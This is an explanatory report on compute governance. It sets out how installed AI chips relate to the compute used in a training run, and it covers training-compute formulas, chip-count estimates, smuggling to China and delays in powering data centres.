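# Installed and used AI compute, and what the gap between them means for compute governance

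## The quantities between a chip and a training run

Installed AI compute is the arithmetic that all the AI chips delivered to an owner could perform if they all ran at full speed. Used compute is the arithmetic they actually perform, which is much less, and the share that goes into any one AI model is smaller still. Compute governance, the attempt to oversee advanced AI through the hardware it runs on, has to deal with all three quantities, because officials can count chips fairly easily but worry mostly about models.

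An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, such as the H100; Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium serve the same purpose. One chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Developers link thousands of chips through a fast network into a cluster, usually inside a single data centre. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, reports that Meta used 16,384 H100s to train its model Llama 3.1 405B.

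A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. In training, the cluster runs text through the model in small pieces called tokens, compares the model's predictions with the real text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this process, typically for two to four months. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as to answer a customer's question. A large training run needs its chips close together, while inference can run on smaller groups of chips in many places.

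Governments look to compute because it is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the usual starting point for the case, lists four properties of compute: large-scale AI needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so others can detect it; chips are easier to withhold than algorithms; a few firms control key steps of chip production; and computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". The last claim holds well for chips when they leave the factory. It holds less well for what happens to them afterwards, which causes most of the difficulty in judging a training run from its hardware.

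### Operations, rates and number formats

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication or an addition. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. FLOP and FLOP/s are related like distance and speed, and confusing them is the most common mistake in the subject. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model, so it corresponds to distance. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) illustrate the difference with an Nvidia A100, an older chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. They call the example simplified. It assumes that the chip runs at its rated speed for the whole week, which no chip in a real training run does.

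That rated speed is the peak rate, the maximum on the manufacturer's datasheet. Each chip has several peak rates, because the rate depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the rate. Until recently, training mostly used 16-bit numbers, but 8-bit and 4-bit formats are now common in AI work. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP/s (close to 10¹⁵) with 16-bit numbers and at about twice that with 8-bit numbers.

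NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100 lists figures twice as high, 1,979 trillion at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits, with an asterisk because they assume sparsity. This feature speeds up models in which half of the parameters in each small group are zero, and NVIDIA says it doubles the standard rate. Ordinary training does not use it, so the right figure is the "dense" peak, which is half the printed one. Because 1,979 trillion is both the chip's sparse 16-bit rate and its dense 8-bit rate, anyone who copies the number without checking which is meant can be wrong by a factor of two.

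To add up different kinds of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, divides each chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The choice of 8 bits usually matters little, because most chips roughly double their peak speed when the number of bits halves, but Nvidia's Rubin is an exception. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* lists it at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits and 35 × 10¹⁵ for 4-bit training. One Rubin is therefore equivalent to almost nine H100s at 8 bits but only about four at 16.

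The unit also describes inference poorly, since inference depends heavily on memory and on links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Peak arithmetic is a better guide for training, though it is still a specification rather than measured performance.

### The chain from chips to a run

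Seven factors connect a stock of chips with the compute of one training run:

**training compute = chips installed × share powered × busy share × peak rate × MFU × time × share given to the run**

*Chips installed* is the number of chips delivered to an owner. It is the most visible factor because it can be estimated from sales figures, company accounts and customs records, though most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chip types have an uncertainty range of about a factor of two. A delivery count does not show whether the chips have been plugged in or who uses them, since many owners rent their chips to others.

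The *share powered* is the part of the stock that is connected, cooled and switched on. Chips can sit in warehouses while their owner waits for electricity. Outsiders can see some of this because data centres are large buildings with large grid connections. But a site's power supply gives only an upper limit on the chips running there, and roughly half of the power a site draws goes to other equipment.

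The *busy share* is the fraction of a chip's powered hours in which it is doing work. A chip that a customer has reserved but left idle is not busy, even though it has power and earns its owner money. The operator can see the busy share, and an inspector with a meter on the servers might too, but outsiders see almost nothing of it.

The *peak rate* can be looked up in public specifications by anyone who knows the chip model and the number format. The developer chooses the format, and a visitor could not identify it by looking at the racks. *MFU*, model FLOP utilization, is the fraction of the peak that goes into useful training arithmetic, and normally only the developer can measure it. *Time* is the length of the period in question. If that period is the training run, the developer may announce its length, or outsiders may guess it from release dates.

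The remaining quantity is the *share given to the run*, the fraction of busy chip-time that went to training this model rather than to inference, experiments or other models. It can be small. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and all research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, so any single training run could have received at most about half. No one outside the company can observe the split directly.

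Textbook formulas are shorter. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* multiplies training time, number of chips, peak rate and utilization, and Erben and colleagues do the same. Both start with the chips already assigned to the run, so they omit the three shares. A developer can start from that number, but a government that knows only how many chips a company bought needs the longer formula.

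### The 6 FLOP rule

There is a second route to training compute that does not involve chips at all. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

**training compute ≈ 6 × N × D**

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the chip adds the result to a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP. The backward pass then works out how to correct the model, and for each layer it needs two calculations of about the same size: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the correction can travel further back. That adds 4 FLOP.

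N counts only the parameters that each token uses. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, so using their total parameter count would give far too high an answer. The rule also ignores attention, which relates tokens to one another and takes more compute as the text gets longer. Erben and colleagues compared the rule with a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B. The rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. The rule would no longer be reliable for training mainly on very long texts, of 100,000 tokens or more.

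### MFU and HFU

The rule makes it possible to say how much of a chip's speed ends up in the model. In the notation of *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026), extended to a whole cluster:

**MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP required per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak rate)**

Hardware FLOP utilization, HFU, has the same denominator and a larger numerator:

**HFU = FLOP actually executed per second ÷ (number of chips × peak rate)**

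HFU and MFU differ when the software recalculates intermediate results to save memory. The backward pass needs results from the forward pass, and in a large model these may not all fit in the chips' memory. The software can discard them and calculate them again when needed. If it recalculates everything, it repeats the forward pass, so the chips execute 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of the 6 the model needs, and HFU is a third higher than MFU. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) describes a method that recalculates only the results that take up a lot of memory but require little arithmetic. With this method, a model with a trillion parameters had an MFU of 56.3% and an HFU of 57.0%.

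MFU belongs in the chain because the main guidance on training compute excludes repeated arithmetic. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, excludes it because it saves memory and adds nothing to the model's capability. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also exclude it. A developer that used full recomputation and put HFU in the chain instead of MFU would overstate its run's compute by a third. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), however, argues for counting all the compute a project uses, including compute for abandoned versions of the model. On that view, HFU would be the right ratio, and the last factor in the chain would cover the whole project.

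Published MFU figures are not all measured the same way, so an analyst should check what each one covers before multiplying with it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own training, gives 21% for steady running and 18% when the average includes slow warm-ups after restarts. Either figure can be used, but an analyst who uses 18% should not deduct the same warm-ups again from the busy share. For Google's TPUs, *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) calculates MFU over only the time the chips spent performing the counted operations, so the busy share has to account for pauses. The peak in MFU's denominator must also be the peak used in the chain. "GPU utilization", a common reading on operators' dashboards, differs from MFU because it can stay high while chips wait for data from memory and MFU falls.

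### A worked example

Suppose a company owns 1,000 H100s and trains a model for 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds, using 16-bit numbers. Each chip has a peak rate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The four fractions below are invented but plausible.

| Factor | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chips installed × peak rate | 1,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Time | 2.59 million seconds | 2.59 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
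| Share powered | 90% | 2.33 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Busy share | 80% | 1.87 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| MFU | 40% | 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Share given to the run | 50% | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP |

The training run receives about 14% of the chips' theoretical maximum compute. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is enough to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 7.8 trillion tokens, compared with 54 trillion at the theoretical maximum.

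If the company switched to 8-bit numbers and kept the same MFU, the run's total would rise to 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP on the same chips in the same month. The Frontier Model Forum recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its precision, and the Commission's guidelines do the same, so the model would also reach a legal threshold twice as fast.

An outsider who knows the chip count, the format and the dates has to guess the rest. They might assume that 80 to 100% of the chips have power, that these are busy 60 to 90% of the time, that MFU is between 20 and 60% (the usual range for language models, according to Erben and colleagues), and that the run gets 10 to 90% of the work. The estimate then falls between 2.5 × 10²² and 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range of about a factor of fifty. The run's share of the work accounts for a factor of nine and MFU for a factor of three. A more exact chip count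 would hardly narrow the range, which weakens the case for trying to find large training runs by counting chips more carefully.

### Which instrument measures which factor

Governments have used or considered several instruments, which apply at different points in the chain. Heim and Koessler distinguish two that people often confuse: a training threshold, which concerns the FLOP spent on a model, and a rule that makes companies report large clusters, which concerns possession of hardware that could equally be used for inference. A workload audit examines what the hardware is used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides that task into checking that the declared uses of large-scale compute are what the owner claims, and checking that there are no undeclared ones. The second check involves compute accounting, which compares the declared uses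 of a set of chips with the computation those chips could have done, to find any unexplained remainder. None of the five instruments below is enough by itself to measure the share of chips that are powered.

| Instrument | What it does | Factor it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Permits or blocks the sale of chips to a country or buyer | Chips installed; peak rate, where the rule depends on chip performance |
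| Chip registry | Records who holds which chips, and where | Chips installed |
| Cluster reporting rule | Makes owners declare clusters above a set FLOP/s | Chips installed × peak rate, for one cluster |
| Training threshold | Attaches duties to models above a set total of FLOP | Training compute, the product of the whole chain |
| Audit of workloads | Checks what the chips in a data centre ran | Busy share, MFU and share given to the run |

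## Counting the AI chips that exist

Chip makers seldom disclose how many AI chips they sell, so analysts estimate the number from public data, either by dividing the makers' revenue by the price of a chip or by dividing the power supply of data centres by the power each chip needs. The revenue method covers almost the whole market but shows little about where the chips went. The power method links chips to a particular building or company, but it works only where someone has found the building or the company has announced a figure.

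Based on revenue, Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, more than half of them during that year. Nvidia's chips make up over 13 million of the total.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. It came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the following three quarters. Epoch AI uses what Nvidia's executives tell investors to split each quarter's revenue among the chip models then on sale. It divides each model's share by an estimated price to get the number of chips, then converts that number to H100-equivalents.

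Price is the weakest input. Reported prices for an H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some are for the bare chip and others are for a share of a complete server. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that outside China the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million for the same period. Its Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low, and since each Blackwell counts as roughly 2.5 H100s, the missing 460,000 chips are equivalent to more than a million H100s. That error is small relative to the world total, but it is about twice the compute that xAI, one of the leading AI developers, owned at the end of the year.

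Estimates for other chipmakers use different methods. Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, which had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Epoch AI attributes around $12 billion of this to Google and divides it by a price per chip, which it estimates from the cost of parts and Broadcom's profit margin. For the TPUv7, it estimates a price of $12,000, with a range of $9,800 to $14,700. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money. Amazon has disclosed a total for its Trainium2 chip, and the Chinese designer Cambricon publishes its unit sales. For Huawei there are only analysts' estimates, which differ widely. Epoch AI leaves out chips by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups, which it thinks make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute.

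### Growth and ownership

The stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In more recent data, the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. If total 2026 sales are also 2.5 times those of 2025, they will add at least 25 million H100-equivalents and bring the stock above 45 million.

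The number of chips grows more slowly than their compute. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Epoch AI found that their combined compute had doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are more powerful. An authority that counted only chips would have missed part of the increase in compute.

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest data centre operators, or "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, about 5.0 million H100-equivalents (90% interval 4.3 to 5.9 million), three quarters of them TPUs. Meta had 2.3 million (1.9 to 2.8 million). CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had about 850,000 (810,000 to 870,000). Its interval is narrow because it publishes its power capacity and, for some years,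 its number of chips.

No such disclosure exists for the hyperscalers' Nvidia chips. Nvidia says only that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates, most of them from 2024, and checks the result against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data centre sales in 2025, Meta for 13%, and Amazon and Google for 9% each. Much of the uncertainty is about Nvidia's total, and an error there would shift the estimates for all its customers in the same direction. Two companies' intervals can therefore overlap even when it is fairly clear which owns more.

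Ownership is also a poor guide to where chips are and who uses them, because American companies build data centres abroad and developers such as OpenAI rent nearly all their chips. A separate Epoch AI dataset, drawn from customs records, indicates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

### From power to chips

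The other method starts with buildings. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate the power capacity and construction dates of large AI data centres. It puts the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 GW and 700,000 H100-equivalents. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) applies a similar approach to individual clusters, recording the power needs, owner and country of each. Such datasets are incomplete, and the data centres Epoch AI tracks hold only a minority of the world's AI compute.

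To get from power to chips, an analyst needs to know how much electricity a data centre uses for each chip. The chip's own rated power is only the start. Epoch AI multiplies it by three overheads:

- **1.53 for the server**, which also contains ordinary processors, storage and the links between its chips.
- **1.14 for other IT equipment**, such as the switches that connect servers to one another.
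- **1.4 for the building**, mainly cooling and losses in the electrical system.

Their product is 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44. The table applies them to the GB200, a common version of Blackwell with a rated power of 1,200 W.

| Power measured at the level of | Watts per GB200 | GB200s that 1 GW supports |
|---|---|---|
| The chip | 1,200 | 833,000 |
| The server | 1,833 | 546,000 |
| All IT equipment | 2,090 | 478,000 |
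| The whole site | 2,926 | 342,000 |

So "a gigawatt of AI compute" can mean very different numbers of chips. Cloud companies usually quote IT power, whereas a site's grid connection has to supply the whole building. Anyone who reads a site's total power as IT power will overestimate its number of chips by 40%. The power figures in Epoch AI's sales dataset cover only the rated power of the chips, so comparing them with data centres' grid capacity without adding the overheads would more than double the estimate of how many chips the sites can run.

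The 2.44 figure applies to GB200 systems at full load. Overheads are proportionally larger for the H100, which has a rated power of 700 W but needs 1,275 W per chip at the server level and 1,454 W per chip for all IT equipment. A megawatt of IT power supports about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to make 1,210 H100-equivalents, so the analyst has to know or guess which generation of chips a data center contains. Air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can also differ in efficiency by a factor of two.

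CoreWeave's accounts are a good check on the figure of 1,454 W per H100, which Epoch AI calculates from specifications. During 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 chips, nearly all Hoppers, and 290 MW of capacity, or 1,472 W per chip. The two figures differ by about 1%, though the comparison assumes that CoreWeave reports IT power.

#### OpenAI's 1.9 GW

OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to chips. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so the model assumes that the chips it added each year were the same mix that Nvidia had been selling about a quarter earlier. By the end of 2025 this gives roughly 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell. Leaving out a few older chips, the calculation is short:

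1. A group of 1.48 Hoppers and one Blackwell needs 1.48 × 1,454 + 2,090 ≈ 4,240 W of IT power.
2. The group counts as 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100-equivalents.
3. A megawatt therefore supports about 945 H100-equivalents, and 1,900 MW supports about 1.8 million.

Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It accounts for rounding in OpenAI's figure, older chips and uncertainty about the overheads. It also assigns a 10% chance that the 1.9 GW is total site power rather than IT power alone. In that case, with an overhead of 1.4, the short calculation would give only about 1.3 million. Epoch AI considers this unlikely because technology companies more often quote IT power and the resulting number of chips looks too small.

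OpenAI's compute can also be estimated from its spending. The company reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, which implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the rental prices of the time. This is close to the estimate based on power. For the end of 2024, however, the spending estimate is 506,000 H100-equivalents and the power estimate is 384,000, so some of the agreement in 2025 may be coincidence.

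The power method did worse with Amazon. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, and a month later Amazon disclosed 1.4 million. The estimate started from two large sites, which seemed to hold about a million of the chips between them, and then relied on guesses about how much of Amazon's fleet was elsewhere. Those guesses are a likelier source of the error than the count at the two sites, and anyone who estimates a company's or country's total from visible sites has to make similar ones.

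### What the counts miss

Nvidia records revenue when it hands chips to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, so some of the 20 million chips had not reached their final owner by the end of 2025. Getting a delivered chip running can take weeks or months more. The total excludes Nvidia's own unsold stock, worth $21 billion at the time.

Retired chips matter less, although Epoch AI does not deduct them. The stock tripled in 2025, so chips sold before that year make up only a third of the total, and most of those are probably still in service.

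Chinese chips are harder to count. For 2025, the US Commerce Department put Huawei's output of Ascend AI chips at 200,000, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 805,000. The Commerce figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI stays close to the SemiAnalysis estimate, which is much more detailed. Epoch AI's data on clusters in data centres does not settle the matter, because it includes only verified systems. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses this data, therefore treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

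Smuggled chips are already in the world total because Nvidia sold them, but the sales records show the wrong owner and country. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many reached China. The first takes the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege left legal supply chains, and scales that number up to account for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles. The median estimates are 530,000 and 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

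The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes between 10% and 80%, with a central value of 25% that draws on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, and by the newsletter ChinaTalk fall in a similar range. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's market estimate uses several of CNAS's assumptions.

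Finally, the total depends on the number format used to compare chips. Cambricon's main chip counts as 0.26 H100s at 8-bit speeds, which Epoch AI uses, but 0.35 at the 16-bit speed that other reports give. The world total will become more sensitive to this choice as Nvidia sells its Rubin chips, which count as more than twice as many H100s at 8 bits as at 16. Nvidia had booked no revenue from Rubin chips by July 2026.

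### Errors that matter to a regulator

A registry or an export count removes much of this guesswork because officials record the chips themselves and don't need to estimate prices, profit margins or watts per chip. The record can still be wrong if chips never enter it or move after being recorded. China shows how large these errors can be. The table uses Epoch AI's central estimates up to the end of 2025.

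| Source of China's AI chips | H100-equivalents | In a count of exports to China? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's official sales since 2022 | 400,000 | Yes |
| Huawei, 2024–2025 | 710,000 | No |
| Cambricon, 2024–2025 | 35,000 | No |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips, 2024–2025 | 660,000 | No, recorded under another country |

Recorded exports account for about 22% of this compute, or between 15% and 28% depending on how much smuggling there was. Even the full table leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a practice US rules generally allow.

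Officials know that a registry can miss domestic production, and they can estimate how much. Diversion is a worse problem because the registry entry looks correct. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has established where the rest went. The difference appeared only when someone compared the import records with an inventory. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, calls for meaningful checks on end users after the sale. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* includes draft wording for an AI chip notification requirement in US export rules.

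More accurate world totals would help much less. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train frontier models. That is 0.5% of the chips sold by the end of 2025, so a cluster of that size could go missing without noticeably changing the total. By the central estimate, enough chips have been smuggled to fill six or seven such clusters.

Retirement makes little difference to the world total, but a registry should still track it because an owner could write chips off and then sell them. The registry should list the number of chips of each model rather than a total in H100-equivalents, so that officials can recalculate the total when the usual number format for AI computation changes.

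## Finding out how many chips are switched on

Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100-equivalents covers chips that makers had sold by the end of 2025. Nobody publishes how many of them were running, but Epoch AI estimates the number from its sales figures by assuming a delay between sale and operation. If the delay is one quarter, the chips running at the end of December were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100-equivalents, or 80% of the total. If the delay is two quarters, the figure falls to about 12 million, or 60%.

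A few months matter this much because the stock grows so fast. If the stock multiplies by g each year and every chip waits d years between sale and start-up, then

**share powered ≈ g^(−d)**

With g = 3, as in 2025, a three-month wait leaves 76% of chips powered and a six-month wait leaves 58%, close to Epoch AI's figures. If the stock then grows from 20 million to 45 million chips in 2026, g falls to 2.25 and the same waits leave 82% and 67% powered, even though data centres install chips no faster. The number of waiting chips still rises, from 4–8 million to 8–15 million. An analyst therefore shouldn't apply one year's powered share to the next.

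Epoch AI's reference case is a delay of one quarter, based mainly on CoreWeave's disclosures. In May 2025 CoreWeave reported a "~3 month installation time" between receiving hardware and earning money from it, and by late 2025 it said "within weeks". Chips also spend some time with server makers before that, so a total of one quarter is plausible. But CoreWeave's business depends on getting chips running quickly, and its figures cover hardware that already had a place to be installed.

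### From delivery to operation

A delivered chip needs a building (the "shell"), electricity, cooling and network cabling, and then the operator has to test the whole system. Data centre companies often speak of a "powered shell", a facility whose power and exterior are complete but whose interior is unfinished (Constellation Research, *CoreWeave's great AI infrastructure race*). The best public account of how the work goes wrong is *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which compared developers' promises with permits and satellite images.

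| Step | What must be in place | Reported times |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Land, permits, building | Can exceed 4 years from buying land to delivering the data centre |
| Power | Grid connection or on-site generators; transformers and switchgear | 7–10 years for a grid connection in several metropolitan areas; over a year for most critical equipment |
| Cooling | Chillers, pipes and pumps | Months after the shell, at one New Jersey site |
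| Network and testing | Cabling, software, trial runs | Weeks to about 3 months for installation as a whole, at CoreWeave |

Most of these times don't leave chips waiting. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, explained why in an interview covered by 凤凰网's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026). Amazon commits money to a building about two years ahead but orders servers only a few months ahead, so if it turns out not to need the building, it doesn't buy the servers. A ten-year queue for a grid connection therefore delays the order as well as the building. Chips sit unused when a site falls behind schedule after its owner has ordered them, so the relevant delay is measured from the date the owner expected the site to be ready when it placed the order.

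A data centre in New Jersey, built by DataOne for the cloud company Nebius, fell behind schedule in this way. In March 2025 the plan was to have 25 MW ready by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. The shell was built remarkably fast, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, but late deliveries and the electrical and cooling work delayed the rest. The first 25 MW was ready in about October, and in mid-December workers were still installing the chillers for the next 25 MW. If Nebius had received GB200 chips on the original schedule, roughly 36,000 of them would have been unused at the end of the year (assuming that the megawatts are IT power). Even so, the first 50 MW took only 10 or 11 months, which is very quick for the industry.

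CoreWeave had a similar delay because of Core Scientific, a supplier that was building data centres for it. Core Scientific had planned to start handing over capacity by mid-2025 and later promised 250 MW by the end of the year. Permits, bad weather and a redesign for Nvidia's GB200 delayed the work, and at the end of October several buildings at its campus in Denton, Texas, still had no chillers. In November CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year, which Fortune (2025) attributed to late construction at some of its data centres. CoreWeave expected to receive the missing revenue one quarter later. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that there was "plenty of power right now" and that the real difficulty was powered shells.

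Some delays are much longer, but they leave fewer chips idle than their length suggests. Oracle told investors that a campus in New Mexico would be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029, because the site's generators depend on a gas pipeline that federal regulators have yet to approve. An owner with that much warning can send its chips elsewhere or order them later.

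The same reasoning applies to the widely repeated claim that half of the US data centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. The claim is based on figures from Sightline Climate, a research firm, which counted about 12 GW due in 2026 but only 5 GW under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that the two largest hyperscalers alone are building more than 5 GW for themselves, and that most of the "delayed" projects were announcements without permits, finance or equipment orders. Over six months, their own forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for hyperscalers' own buildings in North America and by less than 5% for rented ones. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast, so it has an interest in discrediting free alternatives. The argument about announcements is still sound, because a project that never ordered a transformer is unlikely to have chips in storage.

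### Amazon's early racks

Scarcity can lead a company to take chips before it has anywhere to run them. In October 2026 Business Insider published details from internal Amazon emails about a process called Early Rack Receipt. According to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout*, Amazon used to take ownership of racks (cabinets full of servers) once they were finished and delivered to a data centre, but now does so earlier in the supply chain. It expected about $5 billion worth of Nvidia GB300 racks in August and roughly $3 billion in each month after that.

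According to the emails, some American sites had floor space for more racks but not enough electricity to turn them on, so the racks went to intermediate warehouses. One team complained that it had no clear forecast for installing them. In *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?*, SecurityDog (2026) reports that an Amazon spokesperson confirmed that the company regularly stores finished hardware near its sites and called this "best business practice", but denied that Amazon as a whole lacks a workable plan for installing it. The remaining disagreement is over how long the racks stay in storage.

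Turning the dollars into chips takes a price per rack. Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Industry Is Lying To You* uses $3 million for a rack of 72 GB200 chips, the model before the GB300. Analysys Mason (2026), a consultancy, gives a GB300 rack's power draw as up to 142 kW. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the deliveries come to:

| | August 2026 | Each later month |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $5 billion | $3 billion |
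| Racks | 1,670 | 1,000 |
| Chips | 120,000 | 72,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 300,000 | 180,000 |
| Power needed for the racks | 237 MW | 142 MW |

A GB300 rack probably costs more than a GB200 rack, which would mean fewer chips. More importantly, the table counts racks as they arrive, and the emails don't show how many were in storage at any one time, which depends on how long they waited. At 72,000 chips a month, an average wait of one month means 72,000 chips in storage, while six months means 432,000, or more than a million H100-equivalents. A one-month wait would be ordinary logistics, but a six-month wait would mean that Amazon was buying chips far ahead of its power supply.

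The wait is probably not trivial. *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰* gives a fuller account of the leaked material, which includes a recording of a staff meeting. Prasad Kalyanaraman, who runs Amazon's AI infrastructure, told staff that plumbers and electricians were so scarce in West Texas that Amazon was paying to house them for the two or three years until a project was finished. He had promised Jassy in 2023 that the capacity shortage would end by 2027, but Amazon now expects demand to exceed supply that year too. Racks arriving at $3 billion a month would need another 1.7 GW of IT power every year, on top of whatever Amazon's other chips require. The company has 13.9 GW in operation and 44 GW in development in the United States.

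In early October the Financial Times reported that Amazon was trying to sell about $8 billion of Nvidia chips to outside investors and rent them back. 龙 also points out that the August and September deliveries add up to the same amount. But this match is weak evidence that the chips are the same, and the newspaper's sources said that the chips for sale were already installed in more than ten data centres.

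### Zitron's $200 billion

Ed Zitron, a writer who is highly critical of the AI industry, thinks the problem goes far beyond Amazon. In *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026), he argues that Nvidia's growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases by companies that "take years to install its GPUs". He estimates that more than $200 billion worth of GPUs are in warehouses, based on an item in company accounts called "construction in progress".

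Construction in progress is the money a company has spent on assets that are not yet in service. Warehoused chips are mostly counted there, and they don't start to depreciate until they are in use. But the item also covers unfinished buildings, generators, transformers, chillers and network equipment, as well as racks that technicians are installing or testing. Published accounts rarely separate these, so an outsider has to assume what fraction is chips, and halving that fraction halves the estimate. The item can also leave out chips that are still at a server maker, because those are on another company's books.

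At the rack price used above, $200 billion buys about 67,000 racks, or 4.8 million chips and 12 million H100-equivalents. If 2026 sales reach the 25 million H100-equivalents that recent growth implies, 12 million is about six months of world output. Zitron's total is therefore not absurd, since it is roughly what Epoch AI's longer delay would produce in a bigger market. At the same prices, a three-month delay would leave about $100 billion of hardware between sale and operation (somewhat less in practice, because Google's TPUs cost less per unit of compute). So perhaps half of the $200 billion could be chips in transit or under installation rather than hoarded.

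The total also fits badly with the claim that installation takes years. If chips typically waited two years, the backlog would include most of the compute ever sold. Zitron's evidence about Microsoft suggests shorter waits. A source told him and The Guardian that Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI chips, and he says those in operation are mostly H100s and H200s, with "a decent amount" of GB200s and GB300s. Nvidia began shipping GB300s in volume only in the second half of 2025, so some of them waited no more than about a year.

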